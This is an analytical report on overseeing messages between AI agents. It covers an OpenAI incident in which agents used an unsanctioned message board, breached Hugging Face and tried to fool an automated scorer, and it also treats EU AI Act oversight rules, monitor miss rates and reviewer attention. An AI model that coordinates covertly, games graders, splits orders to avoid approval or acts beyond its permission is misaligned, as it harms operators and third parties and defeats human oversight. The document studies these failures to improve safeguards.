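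OpenAI is also expanding its use of models that monitor agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but an alert did reach people on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the run continued.

The new rule for responding to alerts may therefore be the most important change. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The teams on call then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

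The new board had more than a thousand messages within three hours, so an hour's delay would still let some information spread, though it would have been a great improvement on eleven days. To make the rule work, OpenAI plans to list the kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and to specify who may stop a run. Both measures would address the problem that responders found the board but leaders did not know about it. Much of this was still under development when OpenAI published its plan, and the published measures include no test of how staff respond to a real alert.

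### Boards outside OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues note reports of similar improvised boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. A separate case involves a public wiki with about 18,000 posts. The analysis is preliminary, so this number is provisional and offers little basis for conclusions about the agents' aims. A public site poses a different problem from Artifactory because the agents' operator can block access to the site from its own network, but cannot take the site offline or make sure that anyone preserves its logs.

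## Human review before delivery and audit afterwards

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to log what certain AI systems do and to give people the means to stop them. Its rules on records and oversight include only one case in which people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

These rules cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered. The Act also covers AI built into certain regulated products. The rules could apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not to one that buys steel brackets.

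### Logs and oversight in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when the system may pose a risk, follow its performance once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. The article does not mention messages between agents, so a company must work out which ones matter for these purposes.

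Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider (the company that supplies the system) to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months, unless another law sets a different one. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). A deployer that keeps logs for only six months may have no record left when a rejected job applicant complains after eight months.

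Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisation chart does not prove such oversight. The company should be able to name the reviewer and show what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where a problem goes next.

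The European Commission's *Article 14* sets the main rule on oversight: providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be "enabled" to understand its limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. A deployer can satisfy this with a trained supervisor who watches the system and can stop it, even if that person never approves any messages.

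The oversight must still match the system's risks and autonomy. If a message could do serious harm within seconds, a person would press a stop button too late, and a regulator could argue that only approval in advance is effective. That argument would depend on the particular system, because the article contains no general duty to approve each output.

Article 14(5) is an example of such a duty for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble, in a passage also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows the two to come from the same organisation and to include the person operating the system. The log must identify the people who verified the match, so an auditor can check that the confirmation took place, but not how carefully they looked.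 The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies the Omnibus as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

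### The cyber agencies' advice

Companies that want guidance sooner can use the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is advice rather than law, but it covers agents in any industry and is more specific than the Act about what agents send each other.

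The agencies recommend keeping a unified audit log of all exchanges between agents and giving agents no write access to logs. If an agent asks to delete log entries, the system should hold the request until a person approves it.

They also recommend that a person approve every high-impact action in advance. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact. Otherwise an agent could avoid review by classifying its own order as routine.

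The agencies list "network egress", or data leaving the network, as an example of an action that may need approval. Read literally, this would cover every request the purchasing agent sends to a supplier. The agencies probably mean something narrower, since they recommend approval where an error would have serious consequences, but each operator has to decide which requests need it.

The agencies acknowledge in their guidance that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. Logs grow quickly and are often repetitive and loosely structured, so they suggest combining human review with automated analysis. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now.

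That August, an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by recommending that people review and approve what their agents do.

### Five readers around the clock

The agents on OpenAI's July message board posted about 70,000 messages and files in roughly 120 hours, or some 583 an hour. If a person had to approve each one before delivery, and each took 30 seconds, one reviewer could handle 120 an hour and the operator would need five reviewers working at all times. Covering those five positions for a full week would take 840 hours of work, or 21 people working 40 hours each.

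Even five readers could not keep up with a peak. They can handle 600 messages an hour, only 17 more than the average. If 1,750 messages, three times the average, arrived in one hour, 1,150 would be left unread at the end of it. Once traffic returned to the average, the readers would need 69 hours to clear the backlog. With six readers throughout, clearing it would take less than eight hours. An operator that holds every message therefore needs substantial spare capacity.

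Thirty seconds may also be too short, because a message often makes sense only to someone who has read the ones before it.

Screening software can reduce the load by selecting the messages that a person should read. The following rates are illustrative, not measured. Suppose 0.1% of the 70,000 messages are harmful, and the software flags 95% of the harmful messages and 2% of the harmless ones:

- Of the 70 harmful messages, it flags about 67.
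- Of the 69,930 harmless messages, it flags about 1,399.

The reader receives about 1,465 alerts, and only one in 22 is real, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when almost every message is harmless. Screening still helps a great deal. If the reader spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes about 122 hours, so one person on duty at all times could nearly keep up. The software misses three or four harmful messages, and the calculation assumes that the reader recognises every real alert.

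### How well people review

Evidence from coding agents casts doubt on that assumption. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would approve them too, and a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. This suggests that people engage with some requests, although they may reject a plan over taste rather than safety.

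Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. A model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this decline may reflect which testers got that far, since people who approve quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

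The testers knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. The gap is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well a purchasing manager would do with the company's money.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another left the decisions to a model. A third group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about kinds of action such as spending money.

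The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that had to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the model. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through themselves.

With four rules per person, this group had 35 members, who blocked 97 of 245 unwanted actions, or about 40%. Requiring approval for each action therefore blocked about 60%, far more than Anthropic's testers blocked. The tasks differed, but one likely reason is that seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were wrong, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones. If so, a reader should do better with screened alerts, of which one in 22 is real, than with unscreened messages, of which one in 1,000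 is harmful.

Screening still depends on how well the reader recognises harmful messages. If the reader in the earlier example recognised only 13.6% of the harmful messages the software flagged, the software and reader together would stop about nine of the 70.

People also find some errors much harder to notice than others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and still felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. An order for 400 brackets in the wrong steel resembles a hidden defect because every field is valid and the total is within budget.

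Giving reviewers more to read does not necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when the display listed an agent's steps at length with summaries in between.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen should therefore make refusing an order as easy as accepting it, without a long form to justify the refusal.

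Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The four that did not all had experts doing realistic tasks from their own field. Three of the nine had a similar design and found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who had little reason to care about the outcome. This is the best evidence that a manager who knows the suppliers and is responsible for the budget would review orders better than paid testers. However, it comes mainly from people who judged individual recommendations, so it is weaker evidence of how well a manager would review the fiftieth order in one afternoon.

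The AI Act requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias but gives no explicit guidance on how. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may simply add a notice about it. They may also have an incentive to design systems that encourage reviewers to overrule the AI too often. For the bracket buyer, reviewers would then let through fewer bad orders but also refuse more good ones.

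### Five ways to review messages

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for the person in charge. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in when something unusual happens, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. An operator can combine these positions and give part of the work to another model.

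| Method | Delay | What slips through | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every message | Reading time plus the queue | Whatever the readers approve by mistake | The reader, and the operator who set the workload |
| Hold irreversible actions | None for most messages, minutes to days for the rest | Harm that the rule does not cover, and mistaken approvals | The operator for the rule, the reader for each approval |
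| Deliver and flag | None | All harmful messages, at least until someone responds | The person on call, and the operator who set the response time |
| Read a sample afterwards | None | All harmful messages at first, and most of them for good | The operator who chose the sample |
| Review by another model | Usually seconds or less | Whatever the model misjudges | The operator who relies on the model |

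Holding every message for review works best when messages are few and the stakes are high, such as a few formal submissions a week. At higher volumes, reviewers face long runs of harmless prompts, the conditions in which Anthropic's testers did worst. It can also be unfair to the reviewer, who is recorded as approving 120 messages an hour when nobody could consider that many properly.

Holding only irreversible actions for approval makes better use of the reviewer's attention. If 2% of the 70,000 messages needed approval, reviewing those 1,400 at two minutes each would take about 47 hours over the five days. Similarly, one engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets a model check his own coding work but reviews each comment the agent makes on other teams' code before it goes out.

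Deciding what counts as irreversible is difficult. The buyer can often cancel an order but can't take back a leaked price limit. A rule that holds orders for approval but delivers questions immediately would let through a question that reveals the limit. The operator therefore needs to check the content of every outgoing message and require approval for those that disclose something sensitive.

A refusal can also be too narrow. If a manager rejects an order for €6,000, the purchasing agent may split it into two orders for €3,000, each small enough not to need approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. It also suggests showing users an action's consequences and whether the action is reversible. A request that reads "commits the company to €6,000, cancellation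 costs €600" gives the manager more useful information than the name of a software function.

Delivering messages immediately and flagging some for review doesn't slow the agents down, but its value depends on how people respond to the flags. If someone takes ten minutes to read an alert, about 97 more messages go out at a rate of 583 an hour. The person on call also needs the authority to stop the agents and has to know when to use it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders found the unsanctioned message board and let the run continue.

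Sampling is cheap and says little about any single message. If a reader examines a random share s of the messages, and k of all the messages are harmful, the chance that the sample contains at least one harmful message is about

1 − (1 − s)^k.

A 5% sample of 70,000 messages is 3,500, or about 29 hours of reading. If 70 of the messages are harmful, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 97%, but if only one is harmful, the chance is 5%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch an agent that regularly reveals prices, provided the reader recognises the disclosures, but unlikely to catch a single disastrous order.

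Review by another model scales best. In Anthropic's design, the reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast filter first flags actions that look dangerous. The model then reasons more carefully about each flagged action and may clear it.

The second stage removes most false alarms and also lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, the share of misses rose from 6.6% to 17%. Applied to the earlier example of 70,000 messages, these rates would give the following results:

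| Screening | Alerts | Harmful messages flagged | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative rates above | 1,465 | 67 | 3 or 4 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 6,009 | 65 | 5 |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | 338 | 58 | 12 |

The rates come from coding and may not carry over to messages between companies, and 52 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. But they show that an operator who limits false alarms to keep the alerts manageable leaves more harm undetected.

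In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A buyer's model could make the same mistake if a planner wrote "get the brackets sorted by Friday" and the purchasing agent took this as permission to pay for stainless steel.

Anthropic also checks work that passes between agents. When one agent delegates a task, the model reviews the instruction first, because the second agent would treat it as coming from the user. When the result comes back, the model reviews everything the second agent did. It can attach a warning at that point but does not withhold the result.

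Evidence from actual use agrees with the test with paid testers. Among coding sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with model review. This evidence is weaker than the test because a model graded the sessions and users with riskier work may have preferred one mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

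A model can't take responsibility for a bad decision. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people, so a reviewing model can assist them but not replace them. In Anthropic's design, a person takes over after the reviewing model has refused three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, the session ends. A purchasing agent that runs overnight needs a similar rule, so that an order is stopped rather than automatically approved when no reviewer is available.

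### What an audit can still do

An audit comes too late to stop a message, but the auditor does not have to keep pace with the agents. Reading all 70,000 messages takes 583 hours in either case. Review before delivery needs five people to keep up, while one person could read the messages afterwards in 15 working weeks. An auditor can also start from a complaint or a suspicious payment and read only the messages around it, with time to compare them against other records.

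The prospect of an audit can also deter misconduct. A supplier that knows the buyer keeps its signed messages has a reason not to let its agent promise delivery dates it can't meet. Whether this prospect deters agents themselves is less certain. OpenAI's agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, and many tried to fool it.

Auditors can also attribute a message to an agent, a company or a person who approved it, but the attribution can be wrong. In a case described by the cyber agencies, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Every log entry carries a trusted agent's identity, so the log looks normal, which delays discovery. The auditor needs evidence from outside the log, such as a call to the manager who supposedly wanted the payment.

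An audit can correct mistakes and keep them from happening again. Anthropic took its 52 test cases from real sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. It used them to measure and tune its model. A buyer who sees in the log that their price limit leaked can add a check before the next negotiation.

The sooner an audit takes place, the more it can correct. If the supplier ships two days after an order, a buyer who reads the log every morning can still cancel an order for the wrong brackets, while one who reads it once a month will have to send them back.
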